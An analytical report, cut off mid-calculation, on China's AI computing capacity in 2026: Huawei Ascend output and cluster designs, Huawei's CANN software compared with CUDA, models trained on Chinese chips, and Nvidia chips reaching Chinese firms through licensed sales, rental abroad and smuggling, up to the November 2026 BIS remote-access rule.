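For 2030, Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM, giving it 18 times the HBM capacity Epoch AI expects at the end of 2026. If Huawei then made only Ascend 980s, and the 980 doubled performance again, it could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in the year. Nvidia would make around seven times as much even if it stopped growing in 2028. Epoch AI calls its calculation rough, and the calculation leaves out the supply of logic dies. Huawei would need 3 to 4.5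 million 980s, each with eight times the arithmetic of a 950. If SMIC's process is only 20 percent denser by then, each 980 would take nearly seven times as much silicon as a 950. At the yields used in the last section, Huawei would need between 65,000 and 100,000 wafers a month, which is most or all of the advanced capacity that China reportedly hopes to have by about 2028. Better yields or chip designs would reduce that number, but memory alone wouldn't be enough to reach Epoch AI's optimistic result.

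### Counting memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic

H100-equivalents understate what Huawei's chips can do in decode, which depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic but roughly the same bandwidth. Epoch AI finds that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Nvidia ships 71 times as much memory bandwidth as Huawei in 2026 and nearly 200 times as much arithmetic. In 2028, the ratios are 32 and 100.

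The same can be done for Huawei's whole output in 2026. Multiplying each chip in the table by its bandwidth gives

750,000 × 1.6 + 430,000 × 3.2 + 320,000 × 4 = 3.9 million TB per second.

Epoch AI's figures imply about 68 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's total is 5.7 percent of Nvidia's by bandwidth, compared with 3.8 percent by arithmetic. Measuring by bandwidth narrows the gap only from about 26 times to about 18, because half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which have slow memory.

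Huawei compares much better with Nvidia per dollar than per chip. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, both offer about 0.2 GB per second of memory bandwidth per dollar, though the B300 offers more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar. The Ascend price is Epoch AI's guess, and if the real price were 60 percent higher, the B300 would also offer about 60 percent more bandwidth per dollar. Still, a Chinese company that mainly wants to run trained models may give up less by buying Huawei than the arithmetic figures suggest, provided it can get the chips.

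### Parity and sufficiency

*Parity* would mean that Huawei produces as much computing power as Nvidia. *Sufficiency* means having enough for a particular purpose, regardless of Nvidia's output. Huawei is far from parity and does not reach it this decade in any of these forecasts. But a government that wants to run one existing model for its own analysts needs only a tiny fraction of Huawei's output, so it could have enough chips even if China's production of computing power stays at 4 percent of Nvidia's.

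Training a frontier model is a harder test. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so the figure for 2026 is a rough extrapolation. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the largest runs have since grown by 4.2 times a year, the long-term average McGuire reports, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The true number could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

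Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Huawei says its new interconnect raises the share of rated arithmetic that a cluster of 100,000 chips achieves from 20 to 35 percent, according to 李. At 35 percent, Huawei's entire output for 2026 would perform

880,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 = 3.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second,

and finish the run in

4 × 10²⁷ ÷ (3.0 × 10²⁰) = 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about five months.

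At 20 percent it would take almost nine months. But the 950PR is poorly suited to training, and without it the run would take nine to fifteen months. A year of Huawei's production could therefore support about one frontier training run, if a single developer got nearly all the chips and could make them work together. Without the 950PRs, the same chips could repeat GPT-4's training in less than three days.

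If frontier training runs keep growing 4.2 times a year, Huawei will find it harder to keep up, because its output in H100-equivalents is growing only about 1.5 times from 2025 to 2026. The chips made in 2028 with only Chinese HBM could complete a frontier run of 2026 size in about four and a half months, but would need more than six years to complete one of 2028 size if the trend continues. Export controls can therefore keep China behind the frontier for years without preventing it from eventually training models as large as today's best. Whether that is enough depends on whether the states imposing the controls fear a relative disadvantage or a particular dangerous capability.

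A developer that used Huawei's output for training would also have little left for its users, because training and decode both need the chips with HBM. If all the 910Cs and 950DTs went into the training run, only the 950PRs would remain, with 31 percent of the year's memory bandwidth. Those chips could process prompts quickly but would generate answers slowly. For now, Chinese developers avoid choosing between training and serving users by using foreign chips. DeepSeek and other leading laboratories still train largely on Nvidia hardware, according to The Straits Times, and run more of their finished models on domestic chips.

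## Joining weaker chips into large systems, and the software they need

Huawei's newest AI chip has about half the rated computing performance of Nvidia's H100, so a Chinese developer has to connect many more chips than an American developer to build an equally powerful cluster. Huawei sells systems that join hundreds or thousands of its Ascend chips over fast optical links, and Epoch AI considers this the area where the company competes best with Nvidia. The chips in such a system have to exchange data constantly, and they do useful work only if the software keeps them supplied with data. Depending on how well the software does this, the same chips can deliver a tenth or a third of their rated performance.

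### Rated and achieved performance

The usual measure of the difference, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's rated arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ rated operations per second.

In training, each token takes about six operations for every parameter (weight) that the model uses on it. A model that uses 17 billion parameters per token needs about 100 billion operations for each one. If a 910C, with a rating of about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, gets through 2,500 tokens a second, its utilisation is

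2,500 × 6 × 17 × 10⁹ ÷ (780 × 10¹²) = 0.33.

For the other two-thirds of the time, in effect, the chip is waiting for its memory, for other chips or for instructions.

Engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which means refining the model after DeepSeek had trained it. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so they had to divide it among many chips. Communication between chips took 52 percent of their running time, according to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). Almost half of that time was spent combining the results of calculations split among several chips, and more than a third was spent passing data between groups of chips that held different layers of the model.

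Individual chips also lost time fetching data. Their arithmetic units were busy more than 90 percent of the time during large matrix multiplications, but only about 10 percent during the slowest part of the attention calculation, which picks out relevant earlier text, because the data it needed was scattered in pieces. The engineers changed how they divided the model and rewrote the slowest programs, which raised utilisation from 11.67 to 34.22 percent. The same chips then did nearly three times as much work, a bigger gain than the doubling Huawei promises between the 950DT and the 960DT.

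Nvidia's chips fall well short of their ratings too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21 percent on Nvidia's B300 during a language model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, or 18 percent counting the slow periods after restarts. The B300 is still faster than the Ascend 910C, performing about 470 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 21 percent utilisation, compared with about 270 trillion for the 910C at 34 percent. A faster chip finishes its arithmetic sooner and then has to wait for data, which tends to lower its utilisation. The two teams were also doing different jobs, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

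### Full-speed and layered networks

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, contains 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 Huawei CPUs. It fills 16 racks, four of them with switches, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow. Each of the 48 servers holds eight Ascends and seven switches. The switches in each server connect to a second level of switches, each with 48 ports, one for every server. The links out of a server can therefore carry as much data as the links inside it.

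Engineers call such a network non-blocking because all the chips can communicate at full speed at once, regardless of where they are in the system. Zuo and colleagues report that sending data to another server reduces a chip's bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Programmers can therefore mostly ignore which server each chip is in.

Nvidia's NVL72 also has a non-blocking network, but it connects only 72 chips in one rack. Each chip can send 0.9 terabytes per second (TB/s) within the rack, more than twice the CloudMatrix's 0.4 TB/s, but only 0.1 TB/s outside it. Nvidia therefore relies on software to keep the heaviest communication inside the rack. The chips are powerful enough that one rack can hold quite a large share of a job, so Nvidia has less need for a bigger network.

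The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026, joins 8,192 of the newer Ascend 950s. Epoch AI says that Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for thousands of chips. Instead, the network has layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the system. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

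| System | Chips | Each chip can send | Non-blocking | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | yes | shipping |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | no | Q4 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | yes | shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | yes | second half of 2026 |

The Atlas figure of 1.0 TB/s is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may not receive it that fast. Suppose the chips in a 1,024-chip group can exchange data at the full rate, but the links out of the group can carry only a quarter of what its chips can send. If every chip sends data to another group at once, each gets 0.25 TB/s, less than in the older CloudMatrix. Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth between distant parts of the system, which is the figure a buyer would need most, so the real ratio could be better or worse.

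Layered networks can work well. Google connects up to 9,216 of its own AI chips in a network where the distance between chips also matters, and compensates by placing each part of a job carefully. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) reports that Huawei introduced a larger layered system, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, in September 2026. Huawei plans to use 15,488 chips in it. Nvidia is also making its systems larger, with a 576-chip system due in 2028.

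### What 8,192 weaker chips add up to

An Ascend 950 has a rating of 2 petaflops (PFLOPS) on 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia's B300 has 13.5. One Atlas 950 and one rack of B300s therefore have

8,192 × 2 = 16,384 petaflops

72 × 13.5 = 972 petaflops.

Dividing one by the other gives 16.9, so on paper the Huawei system equals about 17 Nvidia racks, or a little over 1,200 B300s. It would equal only 6.5 racks of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

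The comparison depends heavily on the measure used. Nvidia designed the B300 to be especially fast on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mostly for running models. On 8-bit numbers, the Atlas 950 equals about 25 racks, assuming the B300 does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. By memory bandwidth, 8,192 Ascend 950DTs equal 57 racks, while the same number of 950PRs, which have slower memory, equal 23.

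None of these figures includes power. Huawei needs almost seven times as many chips for the same 4-bit arithmetic, and each has its own memory and optical links, which also use electricity. SMIC's older manufacturing process also means each operation uses more energy. The price is probably higher too. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the Ascends alone would cost $164 million, compared with about $49 million for the equivalent B300s.

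More chips also mean more failures. If each chip and its links failed once in five years on average, 8,192 of them would have about 4.5 failures a day, compared with one every day and a half for the equivalent B300s. Chips in a training run usually work in lockstep, so one failure can stop them all until the operators reload the last saved copy of the model. China Telecom, a state-owned operator that trains its own models, says it has cut recovery time on a large Ascend cluster from three hours to minutes, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). At 4.5 failures a day, three-hour recoveries would stop training for more than half of every day, while ten-minute recoveries would stop it for 45 minutes.

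Congestion and software could change the result just as much. Even on a cluster of 512 chips, assigning a job to servers at random can make it two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. If the Ascends reached 20 percent utilisation while the B300s reached 35 percent, the figure of 17 racks would fall to fewer than ten.

### Which workloads suit the design

Huawei's large systems work best on jobs that software can divide so that most heavy communication stays local. A good candidate is running a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer weights to store and read. The chips then exchange many very small messages. Huawei says 96 percent of them are two bytes long, so the number of messages a chip can handle per second matters more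 than the bandwidth of its links.

Zuo and colleagues tested this on the CloudMatrix 384 with DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts in each such layer. They spread the experts and some copies over 320 dies, one per die. Each Ascend chip generated 1,943 tokens a second while keeping the wait for each user's next token below 50 milliseconds. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 tokens a second for each of its Nvidia H800s, which have a higher rated computing speed.

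This is good evidence that a fast network can make up for a weaker chip in decode, but it doesn't show that the CloudMatrix is better. DeepSeek's figure comes from serving real users, whose requests vary, while Huawei ran a controlled test of its own product. When the engineers required a wait of less than 15 milliseconds, the speed fell to 538 tokens a second per chip. The CloudMatrix's network is non-blocking, so the result may not apply to the Atlas 950, whose network is layered.

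The Atlas 950 is poorly suited to work in which every chip exchanges large amounts of data with distant chips. Training can require this, because the chips regularly have to combine their updates to the model. Developers can reduce this traffic by keeping a complete copy of the model in each part of the system, so that only the updates travel far.

### What CUDA and CANN do

Most AI developers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which lets them describe calculations without saying how a particular chip should carry them out. To run on a chip, each calculation needs a kernel, a small program written for that chip. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels. It includes libraries of fast, ready-made kernels and software that moves data between chips.

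CANN is Huawei's equivalent. Its driver controls the chip, its runtime manages memory and schedules the work, and its libraries provide kernels and communication routines. Its graph engine examines the whole model and merges operations so that the chip accesses memory less often. An adapter connects CANN to PyTorch, and Huawei also offers its own framework, MindSpore.

Developers stay with CUDA partly because they have used it for so long. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) traces the habit to 2012, when researchers used Nvidia chips to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom. Researchers have since written and tested an enormous amount of code for CUDA. China Telecom's engineers said moving to a Chinese framework was like resetting that accumulated knowledge to zero, because they had to reproduce every step themselves.

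Huawei's engineers describe the move as "almost friction-free" for existing work, but *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports several difficulties. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend devices. They needed twelve patches to the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. One bug corrupted the output without causing a crash. Yu also had to turn off several features meant to make the models faster, and run a separate program that checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it after faults. The server's output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell when Yu added more.

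Both versions worked in the end, and Yu concluded that the hardware was capable but that engineering time would cost more than buying it. The study covers one server and one software line, and Yu chose models that use the least tested features. It also has no matching trial on Nvidia chips, which probably makes Ascend look somewhat worse than it should. New models cause trouble on Nvidia and AMD chips too. SemiAnalysis found that one of Nvidia's programs for running models didn't work well with DeepSeek-V4 at first, and SemiAnalysis had to repair some of the program's code. AMD's software also worked poorly in the first days.

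Developers could avoid much of this work if they could write a kernel once and use it on any chip. Triton and TileLang are programming languages designed for this, and DeepSeek included TileLang kernels with its V3.2 model. On Ascend, portable kernels are still much slower than native ones. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) leaves Triton out of its tests on the 910B because Triton kernels were far slower than Huawei's own. The Shenzhen engineers also rewrote Triton kernels in Huawei's language to use the chip properly.

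Part of the difficulty comes from the hardware. Earlier Ascends apply one instruction to a whole block of data, while CUDA programmers write code for many separate threads. The Ascend 950 also supports the thread-based style, and Huawei gave up some of its limited chip area to add it. Code written for Nvidia should be easier to move to the 950, so complaints about the 910 series may overstate the trouble its successors will cause.

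### How Chinese laboratories could improve CANN

Nvidia's software is good partly because the leading AI companies push it to its limits and report the weak points they find. Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei. Their shortage of chips gives them a strong incentive, and Epoch AI notes that their habit of publishing methods would help the improvements spread.

Some problems appear only on large clusters. The CPUs that direct the Ascends also run background tasks, which can interrupt training. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that when China Telecom's engineers reserved some CPU cores for training, speed rose by 1 to 2 percent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192. Huawei is unlikely to have learned this from customers with only a few servers each.

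Huawei is trying to attract such users. It has made many parts of CANN open source, and in September 2026 it released the code it used to train its openPangu-2.0 model (TechNode, *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code*, 2026). Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, describe Huawei engineers working with the Chinese AI company MiniMax to run its models on Ascend.

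AI may reduce CUDA's advantage. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent that rewrites Ascend kernels, tests them and keeps the faster versions. If such agents become good enough, a developer could move a model to a new chip without hiring scarce specialists. For now, agents work better with CUDA because their underlying models were trained on far more CUDA code.

Export controls strengthen this feedback by pushing engineers to use Ascend, much as they pushed customers to Chinese chipmakers. They also take up time those engineers could have spent on their models. Epoch AI thinks CANN is still years behind CUDA and that Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia when they can get it, so for now the switch probably hurts the laboratories more than it helps Huawei.

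### Running, adapting and training

News stories often say that a model "uses" Huawei chips, which can mean different things. A model *runs on* Huawei's Ascend chips if they can generate its answers, whatever hardware its developers trained it on. It is *adapted* to Ascend if engineers changed its kernels or design so that it runs well there. It was *trained from the start* on Ascend if its pretraining took place on those chips. Pretraining is the hardest test because small numerical errors can build up over such a long run and spoil the result.

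According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. This account is second-hand and gives no technical details, so it is hard to tell whether the chips, the network or Huawei's CANN software was the main cause.

DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, is a well-supported case of adaptation. Several Chinese chipmakers had it running on their products the day it was released. TrendForce says only Nvidia had managed this with earlier models. According to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report says the company used both Nvidia and Ascend hardware to check its method for spreading experts across chips.

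The evidence about V4's training is weaker. Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia chips, according to *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, a Reuters report in The Daily Star. "Part" could mean a short final stage or most of the run.

The Shenzhen project is much better documented, but it covers only post-training. Its engineers trained V4-Pro to solve planning and scheduling problems, and the model's average score on four tests rose from 70.16 to 77.33 percent. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs were used to post-train a DeepSeek model the same size as V4-Pro. This is probably the same project.

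Chip counts like that one may be double the real number, because a 910C contains two dies and some engineers count each die as a chip. *IndexServe* (2026) lists 768 "910C NPUs" in a system that Huawei says has 384. The Shenzhen engineers list each 910C with 64 GB of memory, half of what the whole chip has, so they seem to count dies too. If the city government did the same, the cluster had only 500 chips.

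China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, released in November 2026, is the best documented case of pretraining on Ascend. The company says it trained the model entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The engineers designed it around the chip, which is good at large matrix multiplications but has limited memory bandwidth. They chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10 percent faster. They also split a complete copy of the model across each tightly connected system and sent only the updates between systems, where previously they had divided the layers among groups of chips that had to wait for one another. This change sped up training by another 16 percent.

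In a live broadcast, the team said that its 910Cs had gone from 60 to 93 percent of the efficiency of Nvidia chips with the same computing power, and that the cluster was available more than 96 percent of the time. The 93 percent is relative to the Nvidia chips' utilisation, so if those chips used 35 percent of their rated computing power, the 910Cs would have used about 33 percent. The claim is plausible next to the 34 percent from Shenzhen, but it is the team's own comparison and depends on how well the Nvidia chips were running.

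Xing4.1-Preview seems to be a competitive model. It came third for both coding and agent tasks in the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation. But the cluster was small by frontier standards. On paper, 8,192 910Cs equal about 6,500 H100s, or half that if China Telecom counted each chip's two dies separately. At 35 percent utilisation, 6,500 H100s could repeat a training run of GPT-4's size in about 100 days. A run of the size estimated for the end of 2026 would take them more than 50 years.

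China Telecom is now training a model with a trillion parameters on Ascend, and the larger size has exposed new faults. At one point the model predicted its training text better than the smaller, 285-billion-parameter model did but scored worse on tests. The engineers traced this to small differences between the calculations used in training and those used to run the trained model, which had done no visible harm at the smaller size. They had to make the two match layer by layer. A successful run at one size is therefore only limited evidence that a larger run will work.

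Other developers have trained smaller or more specialised models on Chinese chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) covers several, including GLM-Image, an image generator from the Beijing company Zhipu. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its Kunlun chips to continue the pretraining of a model that handles text and images, and Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips, according to Hugging Face. Huawei counts more than 40 models that developers have trained directly on Ascend and CANN, but this count gives a small research model the same weight as a large commercial one.

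Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training. By November, Xing4.1-Preview made that judgement look a little too harsh, though it still fits the largest models. DeepSeek now plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend, according to unnamed industry sources in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A completed run would be much stronger evidence of progress in training than another release-day adaptation, especially because DeepSeek's earlier attempt failed in 2025.

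## The foreign chips that Chinese companies still buy, rent and smuggle

Leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips, which they buy under licence, rent in other countries or get from smugglers. Foreign chips supplied about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies around the end of 2025, based on estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. In 2026 Washington opened one of these routes and restricted another, while Beijing kept out most of the chips that Washington had approved for sale.

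### Made in China, located in China or used by Chinese firms

ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies had obtained by any route, and converted the total into H100-equivalents.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
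| Foreign chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips in other countries, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| All | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

Computing power *made in China* comes to about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Legal imports and smuggled chips raise the amount *located in China* to about 1.8 million, and remote access raises the amount *used by Chinese firms* to 2.8 million. Estimates of China's computing power can therefore differ by a factor of three depending on which of these they measure. The lowest figure is the best guide to what China could replace if foreign supply stopped, but even that is too high, because Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 and most of its processors in those years probably contained dies from TSMC.

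Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 25 percent. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million would be about 14 percent of the same world total. The two estimates don't really conflict, because Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers.

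ChinaTalk got its overall range by adding the low ends of the four separate ranges and then the high ends. If the separate ranges are sound, the overall range is probably too wide, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be far off in the same direction. A companion article worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only after they had finished, but with this much uncertainty, such close agreement must be partly luck.

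A reader of the article pointed to another possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips located in China.

The mix has changed since then. Huawei's expected output for 2026, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, would by itself nearly double the made-in-China figure.

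### What Nvidia sold before the H200

Nvidia's H20 was by far its best-selling AI chip in China. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them before the United States began to require licences in April 2025, compared with about 116,000 of the much faster H800, according to ChinaTalk. Together, the H20s have only as much computing power as 224,000 H100s, but each can read its memory at 4 TB per second, which matters for inference. Their combined memory bandwidth is about 6 million TB per second, 1.5 times that of all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

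The licence requirement interrupted H20 sales, and Epoch AI says the pause let Huawei overtake Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Washington approved the H20 again in August 2025, but Beijing banned purchases of Nvidia's AI chips within weeks.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

The H200 went through a similar cycle in 2026. By May, the United States had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 100,000 chips each (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). But in July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that very few had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

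By then Beijing was deciding how many H200s to let in. In July, Chinese officials told several companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese processors for inference. This split suits the strengths of the two kinds of chip. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Most of the remaining licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

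By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report appeared as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same rated arithmetic as an H100, so the consignment compares with Huawei's expected output for 2026 as

600,000 ÷ 880,000 = 0.68.

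Beijing was therefore holding back the equivalent of about two-thirds of a year of Huawei's production. For training, the withheld chips exceeded Huawei's full output for the year, which is about 500,000 H100-equivalents without the 950PR. At 35 percent utilisation, 600,000 H200s could complete a training run of the size estimated for the end of 2026 in just over seven months. The 10,000 that a company such as Tencent received would need more than 36 years for the same run, though they could repeat GPT-4's training in about ten weeks.

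The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company made its $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each. In late 2025 an H200 server on China's unofficial market cost roughly $37,000 per chip, so $2.4 billion probably paid for about 100,000 chips. Nvidia could have sold the others before that quarter, but then Kessler's statement in July would have been badly wrong. Nvidia might also not have recorded the revenue yet, or the Reuters sources might have overestimated the stock.

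Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt to these shipments on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. The company also left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. Chinese customers had little use for more H200s while Beijing was keeping the existing ones out, and that alone may explain the halt. But Nvidia was also under political pressure at home. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. He returned on 23 November, and the board has set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls, according to Kok and colleagues.

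ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, AsiaOne reports. If the card needs no licence, its TPP must be below 4,800, which makes it worth less than 0.3 of an H100. Three million would then provide at most 0.9 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Huawei's output for 2026. The real amount could be far lower. The 3 million figure also counts orders, not deliveries, and Beijing barred a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, in 2025.

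### Renting computing power abroad

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's newest chips without importing them. A data-centre company based outside China can install the chips in, for example, Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A developer in Shenzhen then rents them, trains a model remotely and downloads the finished weights. The controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP in an article on China Money Network.

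This was legal because BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). At the time, remote computing was a minor business and nobody was training large language models. Chinese firms increasingly used remote computing after 2022.

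ChinaTalk considers Southeast Asia the largest source of this capacity. The biggest uncertainty in its estimate is the size of a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk multiplied its total by a guessed factor to allow for unreported clusters. It also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. There are few public allegations about particular customers, but in summer 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

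Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research estimated in Kok and colleagues' report that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's figures imply 36 percent. Together, these support an estimate of about a third, but both figures could be too low if unreported clusters are common.

Before BIS changed the rules, the Institute for Progress (IFP) expected Chinese firms' remote capacity to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million would have been twice Huawei's output for 2026. It would also have given Chinese firms as much computing power abroad as ChinaTalk thinks they had from all sources at the end of 2025.

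The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. During training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so it makes little difference if an engineer's instructions take a fraction of a second to arrive. The delay would matter only if a developer split one run between distant sites. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested, more convincingly, that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Tencent has since said that losing access to advanced computing power could delay a future Hunyuan model, so at least one large company seems to need such chips for development as well as for serving users.

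### How much smuggling there is

The most widely used estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its median is 140,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 17,500 to 780,000. Smuggling could therefore have been either a minor or a major source of supply.

ChinaTalk estimated the 2025 total with a Monte Carlo simulation. Its author chose a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as the volume of shipments and the mix of chips, and a program drew values from those ranges 200,000 times. The median total was 312,000 H100-equivalents. The number of draws adds no evidence, because the result depends on the ranges the author chose. When news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, the author raised the lower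 bound, and the median rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000. Another such case might raise the estimate by a similar amount.

Reports about particular buyers are also hard to verify. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that intermediaries had taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called the idea far-fetched. DeepSeek did not respond to the site's request for comment.

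Prices suggest that smugglers are not meeting demand. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier, a source told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States has not approved for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Restricted machines are evidently on sale, but buyers would be unlikely to pay so much if smugglers could bring in enough to meet demand.

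Smuggled chips may also provide less computing power than they are rated for, because Nvidia won't service them. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to bring in the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to get much closer to the large American cloud companies in computing power. Even the top of ChinaTalk's range, 1.3 million H100-equivalents, is only about a quarter of what Google owns.

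### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export controls to rented computing with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule applies immediately, though BIS is collecting comments until 19 January. In line with an executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

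Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban such services outright. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for European customers would need a licence before offering a large share of them to a Chinese customer.

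"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758,

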